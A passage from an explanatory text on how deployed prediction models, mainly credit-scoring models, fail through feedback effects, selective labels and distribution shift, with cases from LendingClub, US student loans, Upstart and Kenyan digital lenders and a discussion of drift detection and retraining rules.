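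A hospital that monitors only accuracy may withdraw the model, and the heart attacks would return. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results after deployment, such as those outside researchers found for Epic's sepsis alarm, could in principle come from an alarm that worked. They could equally come from a bad model, and a hospital cannot tell which from the AUC alone. Under the conditions of the table above, it would help to know how doctors treated these patients before.

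Retraining could be just as harmful as withdrawal. In the new data, both groups have a 10% risk, so a retrained model would no longer flag anyone. Doctors would stop the treatment, the high-risk group's risk would return to 40%, and the next model would flag them again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the outcome never happens if the prediction is at least 50% and always happens if it is lower. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 0% and 100%, and no stable prediction exists. The result of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon does not apply because the outcome jumps at the threshold.

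If people respond gradually, the predictions can converge with retraining. Suppose the risk is 40% minus half of the predicted risk. Successive models then predict 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, approaching about 27%. But 27% is the risk under the current amount of treatment, and a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment. One solution is to train the model to predict the outcome under each treatment option, which requires assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did.

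### How lending decisions change later scores

A loan affects the borrower's next credit score as well as the lender's profit. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues studied how one round of lending changes a group's average score. They assumed that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying gain an average of 7.5 points, while those with a 60% chance lose an average of 15.

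A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. If it lends only to people above that threshold, it refuses some whose scores would have risen on average, but it does not lower any group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the bank's loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's drop in score relative to the rise from repaying.

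Some fairness rules can push the bank below two-thirds. Suppose the law requires it to approve the same share of applicants in two groups, one of which is smaller and has lower scores. Approving fewer people in the larger group would lose the bank many profitable loans, so it usually loses less money by approving more people in the smaller group, including some who will probably default.

Liu and colleagues simulated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was so cautious with everyone that equal approval rates did not lower that average. A different rule, requiring that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, did not lower average scores in either case.

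These results depend on the assumptions that a score rises by 75 points or falls by 150, that being refused a loan leaves it unchanged, and that the bank judges risk correctly. If the bank underestimates how well the smaller group repays, it lends them too little to begin with, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues propose choosing loans for their effect on the disadvantaged group's scores while limiting the bank's lost profit, but that requires a reliable estimate of the effect.

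A fairer policy can also pay for itself. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model to people who apply again. Accepting someone at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the borrower repays, their higher score makes them a profitable customer next time, and if they default, the lender can turn them away. So a lender that considers only current applications sets its threshold slightly too high.

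Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same credit-score data. Each policy gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1. A policy was fairer if it had a lower refusal rate for the group that the lender refused most often. With score gains of 75 points and losses of 150, every policy with a weight below about 0.19 had a fairer alternative. After one round of lending, that alternative was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and better for one of them. At a weight of 0.19, the minimum score was about 580 instead of 655 for Black applicants and unchanged for white applicants.

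The benefit disappeared when the fairness rule required equal refusal rates, because the lender then also refused more white applicants, who were the majority. In a competitive market, the lender's gain could be smaller than in the simulation, since a borrower who has just improved their credit score may take the next loan from a rival.

Applicants can be worse off even when a lender refuses fewer of them. In an extreme version of the simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Giving more weight to fairness made Black applicants less creditworthy on average, yet the lender's accuracy improved. Refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error, and after more people had defaulted, more of the refusals were correct. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured the lender's losses only on the loans it made, the apparent improvement disappeared.

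### Retraining when some outcomes are missing

The proof that retraining converges assumes that the lender learns everyone's outcome. In practice, the lender learns only whether approved applicants repay, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose the lender in the first example refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 18%. Its first three models predict 10%, 15% and 17.5%, and the fourth predicts 18.75%. The lender then refuses the whole group, although only 10% of them would default at the lender's best rate, and it gets no new repayment data that could correct the prediction.

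Missing labels can make retraining go wrong even when the model's decisions don't affect outcomes. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo imagine a population in which everyone repays. A single feature divides people into a large group, with 90% of the population, and a small one. The model has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours the small group. With complete data, the best setting is zero, which treats both groups alike. But if the lender starts with any preference for the small group, it accepts only those people and sees all of them repay. Retraining then pushes the preference to its maximum, the setting farthest from the best one.

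The example is artificial, because its model is too simple to represent both groups as safe. A more flexible model might avoid the problem. But the example still proves that the usual guarantee fails, and the lender would see no sign of trouble, since everyone it accepted had repaid.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender state a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and train the model to do well even if the true chances are at the worse end of those ranges. They prove that the result of each round of retraining then stays within a limited distance of the result with complete data. In a common type of model, this limit is proportional to the share of applicants the lender rejects multiplied by the average width of the ranges. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, each range runs from 0 to 100% and the product is 0.40. If it can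 narrow each range to 30 percentage points, the product falls to 0.12.

In simulated lending, the method produced results close to those of retraining with complete data. Valdrighi and colleagues also show how to narrow the ranges over time using data from earlier borrowers, provided the relation between features and repayment changes only gradually as the lender changes its model. If a higher interest rate sharply increases defaults, loans made under an old model are of little use for predicting repayment under the new one, and the ranges have to stay wide.

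## Distribution shift: when applicants or the economy change

Suppose a lender's model makes the right prediction for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of gig workers, whose income varies from month to month. While 90% of applicants are salaried, the held-out test shows an accuracy of

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

Then the lender starts advertising in a delivery app, and soon half of its applicants are gig workers. Accuracy falls to

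0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

The model hasn't changed, and its error rate for each kind of applicant is the same as in the test. But out of every 1,000 predictions, 175 are now wrong, up from 75, and 150 of those 175 concern gig workers.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a lender trains and tests a model on and the cases the lender uses it on. It violates the fifth premise, that future cases resemble past ones. The model can cause a shift itself, as when high interest rates push borrowers into default, but applicants and the economy also change for reasons unrelated to the lender.

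### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be an applicant's features and Y the outcome. The chance of meeting any particular combination of the two is

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

where P(X) describes the mix of applicants and P(Y | X) is the risk of default for applicants with given features. Either part can change.

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of applicants changes, but people with the same features carry the same risk as before. (Statisticians call features covariates.) The influx of gig workers is an example. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the idea with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog hasn't changed.

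In a *concept shift*, P(Y | X) changes, so applicants with the same features now have a different risk of default. Suppose 5% of applicants who earn $50,000 and owe $10,000 default, but after rents rise sharply, 9% do. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) calls such a shift "invisible in principle" to anyone who monitors only the inputs.

The same quantity can also be split as P(Y) · P(X | Y). In *label shift*, the overall rate of the outcome, P(Y), changes, but the mix of characteristics among people with the outcome stays the same, as does the mix among people without it. Suppose 2% of a lender's applications come from fraudsters who will never repay, and 60% of fraudsters and 10% of honest applicants apply at night. A night-time application then has an 11% chance of being fraudulent. If a data breach raises the fraudsters' share to 6% and both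 groups' habits stay the same, that chance rises to 28%.

So a label shift also changes P(Y | X), multiplying everyone's odds of the outcome by the same factor, here about 3.1. A lender that knows the new overall rate can therefore correct every score without retraining the model.

Real shifts rarely involve only one of these kinds. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue in *When Shift Happens* (2025) that the usual cause is a change in an unrecorded factor that affects both the features and the outcome. A recession, for example, reduces applicants' incomes, raises the overall default rate and makes default more likely at any given income, so all three kinds of shift happen together.

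An unrecorded influence can even reverse the relationship a model learns. Suppose that within every city, people who earn more default less, but that expensive cities have both higher incomes and more defaults. A model trained on all the cities together, with no record of where each borrower lives, may learn to treat a high income as a sign of default. If the lender then moves into a new city, it will turn away high earners, who are less likely to default than others there. Reddy and colleagues show that features that carry information about the unrecorded influence can help, even if they do not cause the outcome.

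### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of applicants has changed, the lender can still learn from its old records by giving each old case with features x the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

which is the ratio of the new input density to the old one. In the first example, salaried applicants went from 90% to 50% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. Gig workers went from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5. Suppose the old test had 900 salaried applicants, of whom the model got 855 right, and 100 gig workers, of whom it got 70 right. The weighted number of right predictions is 855 × 0.56 + 70 × 5, or about 825 out of 1,000. The lender has found the new accuracy of 82.5% using only the new applications, without waiting two years to see who repays.

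With dozens of features, nobody can calculate the two densities by counting. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) describes the usual shortcut of training a second model to predict whether an application is old or new. If the training data contain equal numbers of each and the model gives some type of application an 80% chance of being new, the weight for that type is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

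The lender can use the same weights to retrain its model, which will then fit gig workers more closely. This helps if the model is too simple to fit both groups well and has been fitting the larger one better. It won't help much if the main problem is that a single month's payslip is a poor measure of a gig worker's income. Heavy weights also reduce the information the data provides. In the example, the 1,000 weighted test cases are about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't be used if the old records contain no gig workers.

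Reweighting cannot correct for a concept shift, because every old case keeps its old outcome. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had identical features and 50 of them defaulted. They all get the same weight w, so their weighted default rate is 50w / 1,000w, which is 5% whatever w is. If the true rate for such people has risen to 9%, no choice of weights will produce that rate. Likewise, if the delivery company cuts its pay and the model's accuracy on gig workers drops to 55%, overall accuracy will be 75%, but the reweighted test will still give 82.5%.

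Wang, who validates models at Citigroup, uses this limitation as a diagnostic. The procedure starts when a bank notices a fall in its model's KS statistic, the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below any given cutoff. The bank first checks whether the fall could be chance. It then reweights the old records to match its current mix of products and sales channels, and then its current mix of applicants. If reweighting lowers the old KS to today's level, the population has become harder to judge and the model may be fine. Wang treats any unexplained part of the fall as consistent with a deterioration of the model itself, which might justify rebuilding it.

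This order makes sense because rebuilding a model is expensive and a change of products doesn't justify it. But the KS statistic, like the AUC, measures how well a model ranks borrowers. For the 3,000 hypothetical borrowers whose default rates all doubled, it would rise from 0.24 to 0.25, so a bank that waited for it to fall would never begin the diagnosis.

### Which kind of shift does the most damage

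The two largest comparisons on tabular data (records in rows and columns, like a lender's) seem to disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models in one place and tested them in another, mostly using census data from American states. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places, and in 87% of these pairs concept shift accounted for over half of the fall.

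The researchers suspect that missing features are to blame. A photograph contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, but a row of census data leaves out much of what determines someone's income. One of their cases supports this. A model trained on data from Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 was right for 81.7% of people in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and the researchers attributed 89% of the difference to concept shift. When they added how well each person speaks English as a feature, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. Much of the apparent concept shift was a difference between people that the original features did not record.

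*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 tasks on which standard models did significantly worse in a new setting. Accuracy fell more where the overall rate of the outcome had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, but the loss had no clear relation to concept shift. One of the largest losses was in lending, where a model that predicted repayment of home-equity loans was 22.6 percentage points less accurate on borrowers from a different range of estimated risk. This is a concern for any lender that plans to expand into riskier loans.

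The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Gardner and colleagues count any change in the overall rate of the outcome as label shift, whatever caused it. If the risk of every type of applicant rises from 5% to 9%, that is a concept shift, but their measure also counts it as a label shift. They also say they were not trying to separate the causes, whereas Liu and colleagues used a method designed to do that. So the evidence for concept shift is stronger, at least when a model trained in one place is used in another.

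It is much weaker for changes over time, which matter more to most lenders. Liu and colleagues included one such case, a model of public health insurance trained on 2010 data and tested on 2017 data. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of that drop.

Neither study found an algorithm that solves the problem. Gardner and colleagues tried 19 methods, many designed for shifting data, and none consistently beat the standard ones. The methods that narrowed the performance gap between old and new settings mostly did so by performing worse in the old one.

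### LendingClub's loans from 2013 and 2016

The best public evidence on lending over time comes from LendingClub. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016 (*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, September 2026). They fixed their tests and thresholds before interpreting any results, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

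The share of loans that defaulted rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, yet all three models ranked borrowers slightly better in 2016 than in the 2013 held-out test. The best model's AUC rose from 0.652 to 0.659. Calibration was poor in 2016, as predicted risks differed from actual risks by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Multiplying every borrower's predicted odds of default by a single factor, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, reduced this error to between 0.5 and 3 points. A lender could not have made this correction at the time, because it requires knowing how many of the loans would default.

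A label shift would change everyone's odds by the same factor, but a concept shift could do so too. To look for deeper changes, Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on the 2016 loans. On average, these had an AUC only 0.013 higher than the old ones, so the features that indicated risk in 2013 still did so in 2016. However, this check is not very sensitive. When the researchers deliberately altered some of the 2016 outcomes, it responded clearly only after they had changed about 9% of them, and only for one type of model.

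The rise in defaults may be an artifact of the dataset, which leaves out loans that were still running when it was compiled. Suppose 1,000 people borrow in 2016 and 160 of them will eventually default, the same 16% as before. When the data are collected, 120 of the 160 have defaulted and 400 of the other 840 have finished repaying. The dataset will contain 520 loans, 23% of them defaults. Shoeibi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rise comes from this omission, because the data do not include the length of each loan or the date of the last update. This is another case of the selective-labels problem, but here the outcomes are missing because of timing rather than because the lender refused applicants.

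Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, asked how often a lender should update its model as conditions change. They started with a model trained on loans issued before 2010 and followed 1.35 million LendingClub loans year by year to 2018. Updating the model only when there were signs of trouble gave steadier performance than retraining it every year and cost about 73% less, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank loans by risk.

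The policy's cost saving depends on an assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating. Steadiness is also an odd goal by itself, because a model that is equally bad every year would meet it. The policy does nothing unless the inputs have changed, so a pure concept shift would not trigger it, however many borrowers defaulted. It also uses each year's outcomes to adjust the model for the next year, but LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years, so a lender would not have known most of those outcomes in time.

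### Student loans that always looked paid

A change in US government policy altered what consumer credit records meant. When the pandemic began in 2020, the government paused payments on federal student loans, and credit reports listed loans that were already behind as current. According to *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), an article on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, the median credit score of student borrowers rose by 11 points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020. For those who had been behind but not in default, it rose by 74 points, from 501 to 575. In late 2022, another programme also marked defaulted loans as current.

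Suppose 1,000 people with student loans apply for a car loan. Before the pause on student-loan payments, 860 of them have clean student-loan records, and 5% of these default on the car loan. The other 140 are behind on their student loans, and 30% of them default on the car loan. The pause makes all 1,000 records clean. If the applicants' behavior doesn't change, 85 will still default, but the default rate among those with clean records rises from 5% to 8.5%. A model trained in 2019 would predict only 50 defaults. Reweighting the old data would not help, because the people in it with clean records defaulted at 5%.

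The pause left borrowers with more money for other debts, which for a while probably made up for some or all of the lost information. Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year, known as the "on-ramp", the government kept missed payments off credit reports and reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days late. By the end of September 2024, 9.7 million people were behind on more than $250 billion of student debt, but their credit reports showed almost none of these missed payments. Those loans made up 15.6% of all student debt, a higher share than before the pandemic.

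Student loan delinquencies returned to credit reports in early 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) groups newly delinquent borrowers by their credit scores at the end of 2024.

| Score before the new mark | Borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
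| Above 720 | 0.4 million | −177 |

More than 2.2 million of them lost over 100 points, and more than a million lost at least 150. For the 2.4 million who had started above 620, the drop could mean a higher interest rate or a refusal. Most of those who had started below 620 would have had trouble getting new credit anyway.

In 2024, a model built on pre-pandemic data would have given clean records too much weight. A model retrained on data from the pause would have learned very little about what a missed student-loan payment means, because nearly every borrower in that data was marked "current". The size of the problem also varied by state. Among borrowers with a payment due in early 2025, 44.6% were behind in Mississippi and 13.7% in Illinois.

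The scores regained some accuracy after the marks returned. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that about 3.6 million borrowers went on to default between October 2025 and March 2026, and that 56% of those with a credit card were behind on that too. But a missed payment in 2025 may not mean quite what it meant in 2019. The new defaulters are older on average, and about three-quarters of them either were up to date in 2019 or had no student-loan payment due. The lower scores may also have caused some of their later trouble by making credit more expensive.

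The damage to lenders as a whole has been small, because borrowers who are behind or in default on their student loans hold only 2.7% of car-loan balances, 2% of credit-card balances and 1% of mortgage balances. The economists believe the largest wave has passed, although about 7 million people on a repayment plan now closing have not yet resumed payments.

### Upstart and the end of the stimulus

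The online lender Upstart went through the same period. Its business depended on a model that forecasts repayment of the loans it arranges, which banks keep or investors buy. Upstart (2022) reported that defaults on its platform fell by about half in the first part of the pandemic, when households were receiving stimulus cheques and spending less. The loans did far better than forecast. From late 2021, as the support ended, defaults returned to their earlier level or went above it. Of the quarterly batches of loans sold since the start of 2018, Upstart expected 12 to beat investors' target return of about 8% a year and 5 to miss it.

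Banks and investors responded by buying fewer loans. American Banker's *Upstart seeks more stable funding after 'unacceptable' revenue drop* reported that Upstart's quarterly revenue was $228 million, instead of the roughly $300 million it had told investors to expect, and that its share price had fallen by about 78% that year. Upstart (2023) later compared the withdrawal of stimulus to a "simulated recession" for its customers. The company cut about 20% of its staff.

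The company's chief executive defended the model in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), which gave default rates for almost two million loans made between 2018 and 2021, grouped by the borrower's ordinary credit score and by Upstart's own risk grade. Among people with similar credit scores, those with worse Upstart grades defaulted more often, but the credit score made little difference among people with the same Upstart grade. Girouard argued that the economy can raise or lower the default rates of all loans, that no model could realistically predict major economic events, and that the model should be judged by whether it separates good borrowers from bad ones.

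The table is decent evidence that the model ranked borrowers well, but it probably overstates the model's advantage over ordinary credit scores. It covers only loans that Upstart had arranged, and someone with a low credit score was likely to get one only if the rest of the application looked good. Such people would default less than others with the same score, which makes the score look less informative than it is. Some of the separation between grades may also come from the higher interest rates that people with worse grades paid.

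But a good ranking does not guarantee a good return. Suppose an investor buys 1,000 one-year loans of $1,000 each at 16% interest, and loses the interest and $700 of the principal on every default. If 6% default, as the model predicted, the investor earns 10.8%. If 12% default, the investor earns 5.7%, however well the model ranked the borrowers. Upstart's table would not show such an error because it combines loans from good and bad years. In the speech where he called separation the "essential litmus test", Girouard also said that the essential measure of credit performance was the return compared with the target. The five batches returned less than their targets.

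Upstart replied that investors should look at the whole cycle. Someone who had put the same amount into every batch could expect 9.8% a year, well above the target, and the banks, which took the safer borrowers, had met or exceeded their targets on every batch up to the end of 2021. This is a reasonable answer for an investor who bought throughout, but it is not much use to one who started buying in late 2021.

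It does nothing for borrowers, who cannot average their loan with other people's. When defaults were half the normal rate, loans did better than forecast because borrowers were paying more than their risk warranted, and some people the model rejected would have been good customers. When defaults rose again, some people got loans that a correct forecast would have priced higher or refused, and those who defaulted will have it on their credit records for years. Then funding became scarce, and applicants found it harder to get a loan however well the model ranked them. Girouard said the model had been adjusted to assume a slowing economy, but that could help only with new loans.

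Another possible explanation for the missed targets is that Upstart moved too quickly into lending to riskier people in 2021, which would be a covariate shift that the company caused itself. When analysts raised this, Girouard answered that lending to people whom banks overlook had always been the plan. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in defaults came from the economy and how much from a different mix of borrowers. Separating the two would require default rates for each risk grade in each quarter.

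Upstart rebuilt its model to react faster to the economy, and in 2025 the model overreacted. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the model detected signs of economic stress over the summer and tightened its standards. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications were at a three-year high. Upstart arranged about $2.9 billion of loans in the quarter, less than the $3.3 billion analysts expected. Girouard conceded that the model was "overreacting". An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market.

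Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, blamed partly the volatility of the outside world and partly the model's design and *sampling variance*, the chance variation in limited data. Sampling variance is a problem for any lender that tries to react quickly. Suppose 2% of new borrowers normally miss their first payment. Among 1,000 loans, the observed rate could easily fall between 1.1% and 2.9% by chance, so a lender that responds to each month's figure will often tighten for no reason. If it waits until it has 4,000 loans, the range narrows to between 1.6% and 2.4%, but by then it has made another 3,000 loans, possibly at the wrong price.

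Girouard said that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, because Upstart's model had corrected itself. Investors may well agree, but under the stricter standards the share of applications that became loans fell by about a seventh, from 23.9%. Some of the people who missed out would have repaid, and Upstart will never learn how many because it didn't make those loans.

### Digital lenders in Kenya

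American lenders at least have long credit histories to use. In Kenya, where 32% of adults borrow from mobile-money providers, many digital lenders have to judge people who have none. For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, published in February 2026, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi spent nine months in 2025 observing how start-ups, banks and telephone companies in Nairobi build credit scores. These lenders use what they call alternative data, such as records of mobile payments and phone-credit purchases. Default rates on digital loans have reached 40%.

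The features are unstable in this market because some borrowers respond to their debts by switching to a new SIM card or taking out one digital loan to repay another. A new SIM card has no bad history, so a clean record may belong to a reliable newcomer or to someone who has just abandoned a debt. As with the American student loans, the same record can come to indicate a different risk, but here the borrowers cause the change. A loan repaid on time with money from a rival lender is also misleading, because it goes into the training data as a success.

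Some lenders start with another country's data. Mwesigwa and colleagues mention a phone-based loan product in an East African country that had no suitable records, so its developers used data from a neighbouring market where digital lending was well established. This may be better than guessing, but it assumes that the same pattern of phone use indicates the same risk in both countries, and nobody can check that assumption until the first loans come due.

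Mwesigwa and colleagues draw on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can calculate from past statistics, and uncertainty, which they cannot. They argue that credit scoring treats much uncertainty as if it were risk, and that lenders keep the scores workable by constantly adapting their models to local conditions and trying to change those conditions to suit the models, making the world "safe for models". An ethnography cannot show how much of the 40% default rate comes from shifting behaviour. Many of these loans cost over 100% a year, and at that price a lot of people would default even if the model had judged them correctly.

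## Detecting and correcting failures after deployment

A lender has its applicants' data as soon as they apply, but it learns whether the model judged them correctly only as their loans come due. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the usual wait for outcomes at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. The lender normally never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Some targets, such as offending or a patient's need for care, never appear in the records.

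Suppose a lender makes 1,000 two-year loans a month, and in January the default rate among new borrowers rises from 5% to 9% with no change in their application forms. By the time the January loans reach the end of their term, the lender has made another 24,000, and about 960 more of those borrowers will default than the model predicted.

The lender can find out sooner by counting early defaults. If a third of all defaults normally happen within six months, the January loans should produce about 17 by July. They will produce 30, which is unlikely to be chance. But "default within six months" is a new proxy target. It misses the borrower who loses a job in month 15, and it rises if borrowers in trouble default earlier than they used to, even if no more of them default overall.

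### Drift tests on the inputs

Because inputs arrive first, most monitoring starts with them. Credit analysts commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI). They sort applicants into bins, such as ranges of income, and compare each bin's share of the new applicants with its share of the old ones:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share).

No term can be negative, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. For the lender whose applicants went from 90% salaried and 10% gig workers to an even split, the index is

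(0.5 − 0.9) · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + (0.5 − 0.1) · ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88.

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The alarm this lender receives is therefore justified.

The cut-offs do not correspond to any particular amount of harm, though. If gig workers had gone from 10% to only 20% of applicants, the index would be 0.08, which counts as stable, but the model's accuracy would have fallen from 92.5% to 90%, a third more errors. And if the model were equally accurate for both kinds of applicant, the even split would still give an index of 0.88, but accuracy would not fall.

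Chance also affects whether the index exceeds the 0.25 cut-off. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change for which the average index was just above the cut-off, but 27.5% of the simulated samples fell below it.

With small samples, the population stability index (PSI) mostly produces false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift tests over 30 simulated days. Each day's batch came from the same census data as the reference, so any alarm was false. With 50 people a day and a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 people it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. Random differences between samples raise the PSI even when nothing has changed. For a feature with ten bins, it then averages about 9 divided by the number of new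 cases, or 0.18 for 50 people, and Singh's data had 14 features.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a feature, did much better. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, and when Singh made the people in the data older, it detected the change on up to 90% of days. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, gave as few false alarms but missed nearly every real change.

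Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of features, greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and without the adjustment. Without an adjustment, testing 14 unrelated features at the usual 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days, so the "standard" version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test probably already included it.

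Large lenders have the opposite problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that, with enough applicants, a significance test detects changes far too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none revealed anything worth acting on.

Over longer periods, the alarm may stay on constantly. Solozobov trained a simple model on LendingClub's 2008 loans and left it unchanged until 2018. The index for the features was above 0.5 in every later year. The index for the model's scores peaked at 1.03 in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, and was 0.82 in 2017, when 27% did. An operator who relied on the index would have been most concerned in one of the years with fewer defaults, although missing data on unfinished loans may exaggerate the later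 rise.

### Why input tests cannot detect a pure concept shift

The PSI would not have alerted the lender whose defaults rose in January. The data on its application forms did not change, so the share of applicants in each bin stayed the same. Each logarithm in the formula would therefore be ln 1, which is zero, and the PSI would be zero even though defaults nearly doubled.

A more sophisticated test would not help, because any statistic that a monitoring system calculates without outcomes depends only on the applicants' features and on the model's scores, which the model calculates from those features. If the joint distribution of the features stays the same, so does the distribution of the statistic, and an alarm is no more likely after the shift than before it. This applies to tests of the scores, of the model's confidence and of combinations of features.

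Solozobov checked this by reversing up to a quarter of the LendingClub outcomes while leaving the features unchanged. The readings of all four monitors stayed the same, as they had to, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. The experiment therefore confirms that the software worked as intended but adds nothing to the proof.

Disagreement between several models might still reveal a pure concept shift, as Solozobov hopes, but only if one of the models has learned from recent outcomes. If the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs X, whose distribution has not changed. Pure concept shift is an extreme case, however. A recession also changes applicants' incomes and debts, so an input alarm can be a reason to look at early repayments more closely.

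### Diagnosis once outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are known, an analyst can test for concept shift directly. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trains one model to tell old transactions from new ones by their features, and a second that also uses the fraud labels. If the second model does better, transactions with the same features must carry a different risk of fraud in the two periods. Across four later periods of 59,054 transactions each, adding the labels did not help. A fraud model trained on the first period also showed no significant loss of performance.

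Shoeibi and colleagues give rules for interpreting this kind of evidence. If the predicted risks are wrong but a single correction to everyone's odds removes most of the error, they suggest recalibrating before considering retraining. If the error remains, and a model trained on new data ranks borrowers much better, they suggest retraining or referring the matter upwards.

Another of their rules is that when checks find nothing, nobody should conclude that the real data are stable if the same checks also fail to respond when the analyst deliberately alters some outcomes. Testing the checks this way is good practice for any monitoring system and takes little effort. The suggested responses have less support, because Shoeibi and colleagues did not test whether following them improves a lender's decisions.

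### Deciding when to retrain and what to accept

An alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the model. To test this, Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, generated 2,000 artificial streams of 1,000 cases, each with one abrupt change near the middle. The models learned continuously from new cases, and every alarm made them start again from scratch.

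Resetting the model when a detector raised an alarm clearly helped if the change in the data was severe. On the streams with a mild change, models did worse with a detector that correctly found the change than with no detector. A reset discards everything the model has learned, including whatever is still true. A higher number of false alarms was associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of model, detector and data, and with lower error in only two. These models received each outcome almost immediately. A lender with two-year loans would wait much longer for outcomes and have far less new data to relearn from, so an unnecessary reset would probably do more harm.

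Responses that take fewer resources than retraining sometimes work as well. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) studied models that make choices about text, such as which department should handle a message. The software acts alone only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets to achieve a promised accuracy. A retraining loop failed the study's preregistered test. It avoided needless retraining when a change did no harm, but only by using as many resources as recalibrating. When a change did make the model worse, rechecking the threshold in every period achieved the promised accuracy most often, although that comparison was exploratory.

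After retraining, someone must decide whether to replace the old model with the new one. The new model may do better on validation data without being an improvement, because analysts often use the same data to choose among many versions. Suppose 20 versions are all as good as the current model, and random error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the version with the highest score will appear, on average, almost two points better than the current model.

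Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this happens across five collections of real and synthetic tasks. Under the obvious rule, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement on data held back from the start. That share was 38% to 64% among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with an apparent gain above two points.

Sunaryono's alternative divides the validation data into three parts. It chooses the best version on two of them and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain is above half a point. Failures fell to between 0% and 1.7% of accepted updates. A simpler method, which reserves some of the data for a final check, gave 0% to 3.2% and accepted fewer updates.

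A cautious rule also rejects some good models. On 11 new datasets, Sunaryono's rule accepted about 25 worthwhile updates per 100 decisions, while the obvious rule accepted about 60.

These trials tested new thresholds and new mixtures of models, and the final check used rows from the same datasets. The rule therefore guards against updates that look good by chance, but not against failures that a held-out test misses. For example, a loan model may stop recognising defaulters because its records contain mostly safe borrowers. It could still pass, since the lender would also test it on mostly safe borrowers.

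### Remedies that conflict

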